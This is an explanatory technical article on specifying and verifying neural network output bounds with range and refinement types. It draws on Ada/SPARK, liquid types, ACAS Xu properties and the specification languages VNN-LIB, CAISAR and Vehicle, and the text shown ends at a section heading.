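# Specifying and verifying output bounds of neural networks with range types and refinement types

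## Types, value ranges and neural networks: the basics

Range types and refinement types are notations from programming languages for stating which values a part of a program may produce. For example, a programmer can declare that a function returns a number between 0 and 2.5, and a tool checks the claim before the program runs. Neural network verification, a younger field with a similar aim, looks for a mathematical proof that every output of a trained network has a required property over a stated set of inputs. Both are relevant when an ordinary program contains a network. The program may declare that a steering angle or a rainfall total lies between two limits, but a learned component computes the number, which leaves open the question of what guarantees the limits.

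The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned forecasting model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version frequently forecast negative rainfall, and that GraphCast, another learned weather model, has the same lack of constraints. The equations of a traditional weather model keep such quantities from going negative, but a learned model doesn't guarantee this unless its designers add a constraint. ECMWF at first clipped the negative values to zero after the forecast, and later built the limit into the model's last layer. An ordinary type checker would not have caught the error, because −3 is a valid floating-point number.

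### From types to refinement types

A type describes a set of values and the operations that a program may apply to them. The type int covers whole numbers, and float covers the finite-precision numbers that computers use to approximate real numbers. Compilers use types to reject, before it runs, a program that would divide a number by a piece of text. Plain types still allow many errors, and the tutorial *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) gives examples: a divisor of type int can be zero, an array index of type int can fall outside the array, and a date made of three integers can name a day that its month does not have.

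A range type closes part of this gap by restricting a numeric type to an interval. The programming language Ada had range types for integers by 1980. *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (Aebi and Furia, 2026) describes a current system, RANGER, in which `[l..u]` means the integers from l to u, `[0..]` means the non-negative integers, and `[0..<n]` means the integers from 0 to n − 1, which are the valid positions in an array of length n. RANGER concentrates on integers, but a neural network's outputs are floats, so bounding them requires a range type such as "the floats from 0 to 2.5".

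A refinement type, which is more general, consists of a base type and a logical condition that every value of the type must satisfy. It is usually written {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ 2.5}, where v is a placeholder for the value and the colon means "such that". Jhala and Vazou define the natural numbers this way, as int{v : 0 ≤ v}, and drop the base type where the context makes it clear. Every range type is a refinement type whose condition is a pair of inequalities, but some refinement types are not range types, and the weather model needs one of these. Convective rain (rain from rising warm air) is part of total rain, so it can never exceed the total, yet the earlier AIFS often forecast more convective rain than total rain. The refinement {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ total} rules out this error, which no fixed interval for convective rain can do.

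Functions have types too. A function type gives one type for the input and another for the output, and with refinements it becomes a contract: if the caller supplies a value that meets the input condition, the function returns a value that meets the output condition. Jhala and Vazou give the example of a function that adds one to a natural number, with the type

x : nat → int{v : x < v}

The output condition here mentions the input x, which makes it a dependent refinement. The output type of Aebi and Furia's clamp function similarly depends on its inputs. The function takes an integer min, an integer max of type `[min..]`, and any integer x, and returns the value closest to x in `[min..max]`. A checker uses logical deduction to establish that a function's code meets such a type, without running the code.

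### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function too, from a list of numbers to a list of numbers, though nobody writes its details by hand. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the standard definition of the feed-forward kind. The network has layers 1 to L, and layer i turns the list of values x(i−1) from the layer before it into a new list

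x(i) = σ(W(i) · x(i−1) + b(i))

The part inside the brackets is an affine map, which multiplies the incoming values by constants called weights, W(i), adds up the products, and adds further constants called biases, b(i). The function σ outside the brackets is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in a layer, together with the calculation that produces it, is a neuron. Activation functions let the network represent more than affine functions, since a chain of affine maps is equivalent to a single affine map, but they also make the output hard to bound.

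*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with about the smallest possible network. It has one input, applies one affine step, 2x + 1, and then one ReLU, so it computes max(0, 2x + 1). For inputs between −1 and 1, the output ranges from 0 to 3.

A real network gets its weights and biases from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data. They argue that a property such as robustness, which requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, cannot come from data alone, because it covers inputs that the data do not contain. Data alone cannot guarantee an output bound for the same reason. Training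 on a million examples whose correct answers all lie between 0 and 2.5 makes an answer of 7 unlikely on similar inputs, but still possible.

### Output bounds and verifiers

Most verification questions about networks have the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", as Cordeiro and colleagues write it, where f is the network, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For an output bound, P defines the input set, which contains the inputs for which the bound is claimed to hold, and Q places the output in a stated range. *AutoSpec* (2024) uses this form, with an interval for each input and an interval [y_min, y_max] for the output. Without a restricted input set, the output may have no upper limit. For example, Albarghouthi's function max(0, 2x + 1) has none if x can be any number.

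Cordeiro and colleagues observe that robustness amounts to a refinement type on a network's input and output. An output bound is a simpler case, in which a predicate P refines the input type and a predicate Q refines the output type.

In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) set out to compute a guaranteed output range without starting from a declared one. The inputs fill a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided region without dents. If the computed range fits inside a declared range, the declared bound holds.

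A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input set and an output bound, and reports that the bound holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. When it reports a failure, it normally supplies a counterexample, which is an input from the set whose output violates the bound. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false bound as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true bound and refutes every false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, but it is hard to build a sound verifier that also proves useful bounds.

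Definitions of completeness vary slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it returns "true" for every true claim, regardless of what it returns for false ones. As the paper notes, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this narrower sense. Such a search is not sound, and neither is ordinary testing.

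### Network N

A small network makes it possible to compare methods by number. Network N has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

In the layered form, the first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the output layer adds the two results, and all biases are zero. Nobody trained N; its round weights keep the arithmetic within reach of pencil and paper. The type it must meet is

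(x1 : {v : −1 ≤ v ≤ 1}, x2 : {v : −1 ≤ v ≤ 1}) → {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ 2.5}

N does meet it, and a little algebra shows why. For any number z, ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. Substituting this into both terms of N gives

y = x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2

The two absolute values always add up to twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so

y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|)

Neither term can exceed 1, so y is at most 2, and the input (1, 0) reaches that value. Since x1 is never below −max(|x1|, |x2|), y is never negative, and the input (−1, 0) gives 0. Any value t in between comes from the input (t/2, 0). The true range of N is therefore [0, 2], ignoring rounding error.

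The declared limit of 2.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 above the true maximum. This margin matters because such algebraic shortcuts are not available for trained networks with thousands of neurons, so verifiers usually compute estimates that enclose the true range. A sound method that computes an upper bound of 2.4 for N proves the type, while a bound of 3 would be correct but too loose to prove or refute it.

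### Ten samples, and what they leave open

Suppose someone has no algebra for N and tries it on ten inputs instead.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
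| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All ten outputs lie between 0 and 1.6, well inside the declared range. Now add one neuron to N and call the result M:

M(x1, x2) = N(x1, x2) + 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The sum x1 + x2 never exceeds 0.9 in the table, so the new neuron contributes 0 in every row, and M produces the same ten outputs as N. N meets the type, but M violates it at the input (1, 1), where N gives 2 and M gives 4. The ten outputs therefore cannot prove that N meets the type, because they would also prove the false claim that M does.

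M exceeds 2.5 on only about 3.9% of the input square, so ten inputs drawn uniformly at random all miss that region about two times in three. A hundred random inputs would probably hit it, but they would probably miss the violations if the neuron were steeper. If 1000 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99) replaces the extra term, the output at (1, 1) rises to about 12, while the violations occupy less than one part in 80,000 of the square. Czumaj and Sohler (2025) study the problem for ReLU networks with inputs of 0 and 1 in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, and they also construct a network to show why random sampling is slow.

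Testing every input would count as a proof, and it is possible in principle because a computer has only finitely many floats, but it would take too long even for N, which has just two inputs. The common 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, which gives about 4.5 × 10^18 input pairs. At a billion evaluations a second, testing them all would take more than 140 years.

Tests are still useful. If 0.1% of inputs broke the bound, 3,000 random tests would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so passing every test is decent evidence that violations are rare among inputs of the kind sampled. A single failure proves that the bound does not hold. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives a small example with the same input square as N, where any output above zero counts as unsafe. The input (0.4, −0.6) produces such an output, so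 no sound verifier could declare the network safe.

The claim that all tested outputs were in range is much weaker than the claim that all possible outputs are in range, and neither implies that the outputs are correct. A network that returned 1 for every input would satisfy N's type. Similarly, a hand-written version of clamp that ignored x and always returned min would still return a value in `[min..max]`. Aebi and Furia acknowledge this limit, and consider range types useful because they exclude some errors and provide documentation.

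Full correctness usually cannot be proved for a neural network. Albarghouthi contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program computes the factorial. The program can be checked against the mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for "this image shows a cat", which is why people train a network for that task. They can, however, define a range for the network's outputs.

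AIFS shows that a model's outputs can stay within the required range and still be wrong. Its new last layer prevents it from forecasting negative rain, but Moldovan and colleagues find that it markedly under-forecasts falls of more than 10 mm. The first operational version also produced spurious spots of rain ("point rain artefacts"), all with non-negative values as the range required, and ECMWF (2025) trained a new version to remove them.

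## Declaring and checking a range in an ordinary program

In the programming language Ada, the compiler enforces a declared range by adding checks that run with the program. SPARK, a subset of Ada with its own proof tools, lets a developer prove in advance that those checks can never fail. A refinement type checker attempts a similar proof during type checking and rejects the program if it cannot prove that a value stays within its declared range.

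### Run-time checks in Ada

An Ada programmer declares a range as a subtype, which is an existing type plus a constraint. The output range of network N would look like this:

```
subtype Output is Float range 0.0 .. 2.5;
```

The Ada Reference Manual's *Scalar Types* defines the range L .. R as every value of the type from L to R, including both ends. When the program assigns a number to a variable of subtype Output, the compiled code compares the number with both limits and raises an exception called Constraint_Error if the number is outside them. The program can catch the exception and, for example, use a safe default. If nothing catches it, the program stops.

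A single line can need several checks. *Proof of Program Integrity*, a course from AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK tools, uses the statement `A (I + J) := P / Q`, which stores a quotient in an array of non-negative integers. The sum I + J can overflow, that is, exceed the largest integer the format can hold, or it can be an index outside the array. Q can be zero, and the quotient can be negative. The division can also overflow if P is the most negative integer and Q is −1, because the format has one more negative integer than positive ones. Each of these failures raises an exception.

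Ada checks floats less strictly. According to GCC's *Pragma Check_Float_Overflow*, a manual page for the Ada compiler GNAT, the plain type Float is unconstrained, so an operation that overflows can produce an infinity or a NaN ("not a number") without raising an exception. Declaring a subtype with a range restores the check, even if the range is as wide as Float's.

Run-time checks cover only the inputs that occur. If an Ada program stored the output of M, the faulty variant of N, in a variable of subtype Output, it would run normally on all ten earlier sample inputs but raise Constraint_Error on (1, 1), where M returns 4. The exception keeps the 4 out of the rest of the program but doesn't supply a valid replacement. The checks also make a program larger and slower, and AdaCore suggests that developers may remove them after proving that they cannot fail.

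### Proofs in SPARK

SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, turns each run-time check into a verification condition, which is a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the check will pass. It sends these formulas to automatic provers, mainly SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether any values of the variables make a formula true.

*Automating the Verification of Floating-Point Programs* (Fumex, Marché and Moy, 2017) describes the translation of a statement that adds 2.0 to a float X. The tool models the addition as the floating-point standard defines it, by taking the exact sum and rounding it to the nearest float. It also adds an assertion that the result is finite, which becomes the verification condition. Previously, the tools could not automatically prove even very simple claims about floats, such as that X + 2.0 is at least 12 when X lies between 10 and 1000, because they overestimated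 the rounding error. The newer version can pass the formula to a solver with built-in rules for floats, which proves the claim.

GNATprove examines each subprogram (Ada's word for a function or procedure) separately. For calls between subprograms, it relies on contracts written as preconditions and postconditions. In an example from AdaCore, a procedure called Increment adds 1 to X, and its precondition requires X to be below the largest integer. GNATprove proves that the addition inside Increment cannot overflow. But Increment has no postcondition, so GNATprove has no information about the value of X after a call. If X starts at two below the maximum, the program can safely call Increment and then add 1 again, yet GNATprove warns that the second addition might overflow. The programmer has to state in a postcondition that Increment adds 1 to X, even though this is obvious to a human reader.

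A warning from GNATprove therefore doesn't always indicate a bug in the code. In another of AdaCore's examples, a procedure raises X towards a cap, C, which starts at 100. GNATprove cannot prove the postcondition, and its counterexample sets C to 0. The programmer assumed that C would stay at 100 but did not declare it constant. With that declaration added, GNATprove proves the postcondition.

### How refinement types came to cover numbers

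Jhala and Vazou describe refinement types as a type-based form of the assertions that Turing, Floyd and Hoare attached to programs. The idea of adding logical constraints to data types goes back at least to Cartwright's work on LISP in 1976. Tim Freeman and Frank Pfenning introduced the name "refinement types" in 1991, for a system that did not involve number ranges.

*Refinement Types for ML*, Freeman's doctoral thesis (1994), presents the system in full. A programmer declares subsets of a data type, such as empty lists, lists with one element and longer lists, and the type checker works out which subset each expression belongs to. In one example, a function returns the last cell of a list, so code that uses the result has to handle only a one-element list. An ordinary compiler for the language ML warns that this code omits the other cases. Freeman's checker infers that the result always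 has exactly one element, so the warning is unnecessary. The checker always finishes because the programmer declares only finitely many subsets, which leaves finitely many possibilities to search.

In 1998, Xi and Pfenning attached integers to types so that a checker could verify array indices with linear programming, a standard method for handling systems of linear inequalities. In 2006, SAGE proved some refinements with an SMT solver before the program ran and checked others at run time. Liquid types followed in 2008 and greatly reduced the annotations programmers had to write. The language F*, from 2011, moved all the checking to compile time. Developers have used it to verify cryptographic code in widely used web browsers, and researchers later tried it on small neural networks.

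### Checking a refinement type step by step

The procedure that Jhala and Vazou teach is easiest to follow on a small function. Take ReLU, restricted here to integers:

relu(x) = if x > 0 then x else 0

with the declared type

x : {v : −2 ≤ v ≤ 2} → {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ 2}

The checker first gives each possible result the most precise type it can. The result x gets the type {v : v = x}, and the result 0 gets {v : v = 0}. The checker also records what must be true when the program reaches each result. The declared input type gives −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 in both branches, and the if-condition adds x > 0 in the first and x ≤ 0 in the second.

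Next, the checker has to show that each result's type is a subtype of the declared output type, so that the value is acceptable wherever the program expects a number from 0 to 2. For refinements, subtyping is logical implication: the narrower condition must imply the wider one. Bierman, Gordon and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic Subtyping with an SMT Solver*, build a whole language on this definition by translating every type into a logical formula. For relu it gives two verification conditions, which must hold for all integers x and v:

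−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and x > 0 and v = x implies 0 ≤ v ≤ 2

−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 0 and v = 0 implies 0 ≤ v ≤ 2

An SMT solver checks an implication by searching for a counterexample. For the first condition, it looks for an x and a v that satisfy everything before "implies" but violate 0 ≤ v ≤ 2. No such pair exists, so the condition is valid. The second condition is valid for the same reason, so relu has its declared type.

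If the programmer had declared the output as {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ 1} instead, the solver would have found the counterexample x = 2, v = 2. Without the if-condition x > 0 in the first formula, the solver could return x = −1, v = −1, and the checker would reject a correct function.

When another part of the program calls relu, the checker uses only relu's type. It must prove that the argument lies between −2 and 2, and it may then assume that the result lies between 0 and 2. A caller that needs a number from 0 to 5 can accept the result, because 0 ≤ v ≤ 2 implies 0 ≤ v ≤ 5. Subtyping reverses for a function's input. A program can use relu where it needs a function that accepts inputs from −1 to 1, because relu accepts every input from −2 to 2.

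These checks depend on the types of the built-in operations. Jhala and Vazou give addition a type under which the result is the exact mathematical sum, so the solver can prove that their add-one function always returns a number greater than its input. On a real machine, adding 1 to the largest integer can wrap around to a smaller number, so the proved claim would be false for that input. They point out that a stricter type for addition that rules out overflow would solve the problem but would require more proof.

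### Why the formulas stay simple

Jhala and Vazou restrict refinements to quantifier-free linear arithmetic, with a few extensions. A linear formula can add variables and multiply them by constants, but cannot multiply two variables together. A quantifier-free refinement contains no "for every" or "there exists". A verification condition can still begin with "for all x and v", because the solver only has to look for a single counterexample. Refinements may also use functions such as the length of an array. The solver assumes only that these functions give equal outputs for equal inputs.

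In principle, a solver can always decide formulas of this kind. Jhala and Vazou don't want one solver's heuristics to determine whether a program type-checks. They also want type checking to be predictable, so that a programmer whose program fails the check can look for the cause in the code and its types without wondering whether the solver failed to reach an answer.

GNATprove accepts a richer logic and loses that guarantee. AdaCore's example is a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its proof relies on the elementary fact that a number which divides both A − B and B also divides A. This fact is non-linear, and none of the three solvers AdaCore tried could prove the function's postcondition, even with the time limit raised to one minute.

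### Inferring refinements

Refinement types can require many annotations, because the checker needs types for intermediate steps as well as the final result. In the benchmark programs for DML, a version of ML with Xi and Pfenning's types, annotations made up about 31% of the program text. In *Liquid Types*, Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala reduced this to under 1% by inferring most refinements.

The method needs a short list of candidate conditions, called qualifiers. Examples are 0 ≤ v and ? ≤ v, where the question mark stands for any variable in the program. Applied to relu without its declared type, the method starts with ordinary type inference, which finds that relu takes an integer and returns an integer. It then puts a placeholder, κ, where the unknown refinement of the output belongs, and generates the same subtyping conditions as before:

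x > 0 and v = x implies κ

x ≤ 0 and v = 0 implies κ

Finally, it searches for the strongest combination of qualifiers that satisfies both lines when it replaces κ. Here 0 ≤ v and x ≤ v both hold in each branch, so the inferred output type is {v : 0 ≤ v and x ≤ v}. For the closely related function max(x, y), Rondon and colleagues infer that the result is at least x and at least y. The search always ends because a program has finitely many variables that can replace the question mark.

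The inferred type for relu is correct but has no upper limit. Finding one would require a limit on the input and a qualifier such as v ≤ 2. Liquid types can therefore fill in many of the steps between an input range and an output range, but someone must still decide which limits matter. They also fail on some safe programs, either because the list of qualifiers lacks the right one or because the subtyping rule is too conservative. Rondon and colleagues suggest adding qualifiers in the first case and a few run-time checks in the second.

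### A weighted average in SPARK

The examples so far use integers or a single addition. In *Making Proofs of Floating-Point Programs Accessible to Regular Developers*, Dross and Kanig use a more realistic example, the weighted average of 100 floats. Their function multiplies each value by its weight, sums the products, and divides by the sum of the weights. Without limits on the inputs, SPARK reports a possible overflow at every arithmetic operation, so they began by choosing ranges for the inputs.

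Each value can be at most 167,772 in magnitude, which is 2^24/100 rounded down. A 32-bit float can represent every whole number up to 2^24 exactly, so adding 100 copies of the largest value causes no rounding error. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and a non-zero weight must be at least 2^−63 (about 10^−19) because dividing by a tiny number could overflow. A plain range cannot express this gap just above zero, so the subtype declaration also includes a logical condition, which effectively makes it a refinement type.

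From these limits, Dross and Kanig worked out a range for every later quantity:

| Quantity | Declared range |
|---|---|
| One value | −167,772 to 167,772 |
| One weight | 0, or 2^−63 to 1 |
| Sum of weights | 0, or 2^−63 to 100 |
| Weighted sum of values | −16,777,200 to 16,777,200 |
| Weighted average | about −1.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 |

A precondition excludes the case in which all weights are zero.

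The declared range for the average is correct but about 10^21 times wider than it needs to be. In exact arithmetic, a weighted average never leaves the range of the values themselves, so it stays within ±167,772. The declared range comes from dividing the largest possible weighted sum by the smallest possible sum of weights. Giving the two sums separate ranges loses the connection between them, and no input produces both extremes. The weighted sum can reach 16,777,200 only if all 100 weights are 1, in which case the weights sum to 100. The weights can sum to 2^−63 only if one weight has that value and the rest are zero, in which case the weighted sum is at most 167,772 × 2^−63. The average is at most 167,772 in both cases.

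Dross and Kanig point out that if the program divided each weight by the sum of the weights first, each ratio would be at most 1, and the provable limit would fall to 16,777,200. They left the program as it was because they only wanted to rule out overflow at this stage, and even 1.5 × 10^26 is well below the largest 32-bit float, about 3.4 × 10^38.

#### The lemmas

SPARK could not prove even these loose ranges without help. The program computes the sum of the weights recursively, adding weight number i to the sum of the first i − 1 weights. The proof that the sum of the first i weights is at most i would be one line in a mathematics textbook:

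sum of first i weights ≤ (i − 1) + weight i ≤ (i − 1) + 1 = i

With floats, rounding could invalidate each step. The first step needs a lemma that if a ≤ b, then a + c ≤ b + c, even after the computer rounds both sums. SPARK's library includes this lemma, along with a similar one for multiplication that its developers proved in Coq, a proof assistant that a person guides. For the final equality, Dross and Kanig added their own lemma that float addition is exact for the whole numbers up to 100.

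A lemma in SPARK is a procedure whose precondition contains the assumptions and whose postcondition contains the conclusion. The programmer calls it where the proof needs it. Such procedures are ghost code, which exists only for verification, and the compiler can leave it out of the finished program.

#### Bounds that depend on an input

Ada's subtypes cannot express the bound "at most i". In refinement type notation, the partial sum would have the output type {v : 0 ≤ v ≤ i}, a dependent refinement because i is an input to the function. SPARK has no dependent types, so the limits of a subtype cannot refer to i. A fixed range from 0 to 100 is correct for every partial sum but too weak for the proof. If the previous partial sum could be as high as 100, adding one more weight could give 101, so the proof would fail at the recursive step.

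Dross and Kanig therefore put the limit in the function's postcondition, which can mention i. They did the same for the weighted sum, whose size after i terms is at most 167,772 × i. The complete sum of the weights and the final average have fixed limits, so they have ordinary subtypes.

#### Recovering a tight range

Dross and Kanig later proved a much narrower range for the average, ±(167,772 + 3.5). They wrote a second version of the calculation as ghost code, using exact fractions instead of floats, and proved that the exact average stays within ±167,772. They then proved that rounding makes the two versions differ by at most about 0.002% of the average size of the values, which is less than 3.5 at worst. Their tests suggest that the float version can exceed 167,772 by at least 1.3, so the range needs some allowance for rounding.

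The improvement required a lot of proof work. The original program has 25 lines and the exact version 34, but the lemmas about rounding error and their proofs take up almost 400. The whole example produced 619 verification conditions, and proving them all took three different solvers. Dross and Kanig also had to use a rounding constant nearly twice as large as necessary, because the solvers could not prove the error bounds for basic operations with a more precise one.

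The work was feasible because the program is short and people wrote it. Each intermediate quantity has a name and a meaning, such as "the sum of the first i weights", so Dross and Kanig could see what its limits should be before asking a solver to confirm them. When a proof failed, they could split it at one of these quantities, state a fact about that quantity, and prove the two halves separately.

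## Stating the required output range of a neural network

The values inside a trained network rarely have a meaning like "the sum of the first i weights", so a requirement on a network usually mentions only its inputs and outputs. It has the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", with precondition P and postcondition Q. As a function type, the same claim is

f : {x : P(x)} → {v : Q(v)}

For network N, P requires both inputs to lie between −1 and 1, and Q requires the output v to satisfy 0 ≤ v ≤ 2.5. A verifier checks only P and Q as written, so if they don't match what their author intended, it can correctly prove a different property from the intended one.

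### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. The advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks, and the properties have since become a standard test for verifiers.

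Each network takes five measurements and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score wins. Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower, and Property 3 covers one that is directly ahead and approaching:

| | Full range | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
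| Distance to intruder, ρ (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Direction of intruder, θ (radians) | −π to π | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Heading of intruder, ψ (radians) | −π to π | any | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | at most 60 | at least 960 |
| Required output | | COC score at most 1,500 | COC score not the lowest |

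Both angles are relative to the aircraft's own heading, so ψ = π means the intruder is flying in the opposite direction. At the speeds in Property 3, the two aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second.

### Limits and orderings

Property 1 is a range with a fixed upper bound and no lower bound. It doesn't determine which advisory the network gives. If COC scores 1,400 and weak left scores 200, Property 1 holds, but the network advises a turn. If COC scores 2,000 and every other advisory scores 3,000, Property 1 fails even though the network advises COC.

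Property 3 is an ordering. It sets no limit on any score and only compares them:

COC > weak left, or COC > weak right, or COC > strong left, or COC > strong right

Adding 1,000 to all five scores would not affect this condition, but it could break Property 1. The rule that a weather model's convective rain cannot exceed its total rain also constrains the order of outputs.

A separate range for each score is sometimes enough to prove an ordering. If COC is always at least 10 and weak left is always at most 5, then Property 3 holds. But if COC ranges from 0 to 20 and weak left from −5 to 15, the ranges overlap and don't prove the ordering, even if COC is always exactly 5 higher than weak left. A verifier can avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

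Specifying an ordering of outputs also requires deciding whether ties satisfy it. The tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, from the developers of the verification platform CAISAR, explains Property 3 with "greater than or equal to", but the code that follows requires COC to be strictly greater than at least one other score. If COC and strong left tie for the lowest score, the outputs satisfy the property as explained but not as coded.

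### Ranges that depend on the input

A fixed range can be too blunt for a controller, because the right response depends on the situation. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use the example of a car on a straight road in a changing crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, s and p, and returns a change in sideways velocity, v. To prove that the car never leaves the road, they need the network to satisfy this property:

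if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, then |v + 2s − p| < 1.25

The road extends 3 metres either side of the centre and the sensor can be off by 0.25, which accounts for the 3.25. Solving the conclusion for v gives a dependent refinement:

{v : p − 2s − 1.25 < v < p − 2s + 1.25}

The permitted range is always 2.5 wide, but its position depends on s and p. With p = 0, a car at s = 1 needs a v between −3.25 and −0.75, while a car at s = −1 needs one between 0.75 and 3.25. These ranges don't overlap, so no fixed range can replace the property. A fixed range that included every permitted value would run from −11 to 11 and would also allow the car to steer off the road.

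### Robustness

Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness, the limit on how much a small input change can alter the output, around a particular input x̂:

for every x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and ε and δ are small constants. The definition compares two runs of the network, one on x̂ and one on x. Since x̂ is a known input, however, anyone can run the network on it once and treat f(x̂) as a constant. The requirement then becomes an ordinary refinement type:

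f : {x : ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε} → {v : ‖f(x̂) − v‖ ≤ δ}

For example, N returns 1 at the input (0.5, 0). If δ = 0.2 and each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, the type requires outputs between 0.8 and 1.2 on the square around that point. N meets this requirement with no margin.

This shortcut doesn't work for global robustness, which applies the same requirement to every pair of nearby inputs. Neither input is known in advance, so the output type has no constant to refer to, and a type that describes a single run cannot express the requirement. The usual solution is to treat two copies of the network as one larger function that takes x and x′ and returns f(x) and f(x′). A refinement on this function can compare the two outputs. N is globally robust with δ = 2ε, because its output is x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|) and neither term can change by more than ε.

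Monotonicity, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output, also needs two runs.

A robust network can still produce outputs outside its declared range. For example, a network that always returns 7 is perfectly robust but violates N's type on every input.

### The same requirement in three languages

Most verifiers read a trained network from a file in the ONNX format and the requirement from a separate file in a language called VNN-LIB. In the current version, VNN-LIB 2.0, the requirement for N looks like this, after a line that gives the version number:

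```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 2.5)))
```

The declaration gives the number format and size of each input and output; here, X is a list of two 32-bit floats. The assertions after it state the ranges. The last assertion describes a violation of the bound, because a verifier for VNN-LIB searches for an input that makes all the assertions true. If the verifier reports "unsatisfiable", no input violates the bound, and N has the required type.

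Writing the requirement backwards makes mistakes more likely. If the last line asserted that the output lies between 0 and 2.5, the verifier would report "satisfiable" as soon as it found one input with an acceptable output, such as (0, 0). Someone could easily misread this result as a proof that N satisfies the bound.

In CAISAR, the author writes the requirement the right way round, and the tool translates it for several different verifiers:

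```
predicate valid_input (i: vector t) =
  (-1.0:t) .<= i[0] .<= (1.0:t)
  /\ (-1.0:t) .<= i[1] .<= (1.0:t)

goal bounded:
  forall i: vector t. has_length i 2 -> valid_input i ->
    (0.0:t) .<= (nn@@i)[0] .<= (2.5:t)
```

Here `t` is the type of 64-bit floats, `/\` means "and", and `nn@@i` is the output of the network `nn` on the input `i`. The type `vector t` doesn't include the vector's length, so the goal needs a separate condition, `has_length i 2`.

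The third language, Vehicle, does include the length in the type:

```
@network
net : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

validInput : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
validInput x = forall i . -1 <= x ! i <= 1

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x . validInput x => 0 <= net x ! 0 <= 2.5
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and `x ! i` means element i of x. Vehicle's type checker rejects a specification that asks for the third element of a two-element input. The compiler turns a single specification into a training objective, a set of queries for a verifier, and definitions for proofs about the surrounding program (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, *Vehicle*, 2025).

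None of the three languages makes the range part of the type. CAISAR comes closest, with a module in its newer library, `Float64WithBounds`, that lets an author record limits of 0 and 1 for every pixel of an image. But these limits are ordinary values that take effect only where the author applies the predicate `valid`. Without it, the goal also covers inputs outside the limits. In a language with full refinement types, such as F*, the range can be part of the type, so the author doesn't have to repeat it in each claim.

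The difference in length is small for N but large for images. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for a network with just under 800 inputs and ten output classes. The property takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0, which needs separate limits for each pixel. In CAISAR and Vehicle, a single "for all" covers every pixel.

### The current state of VNN-LIB

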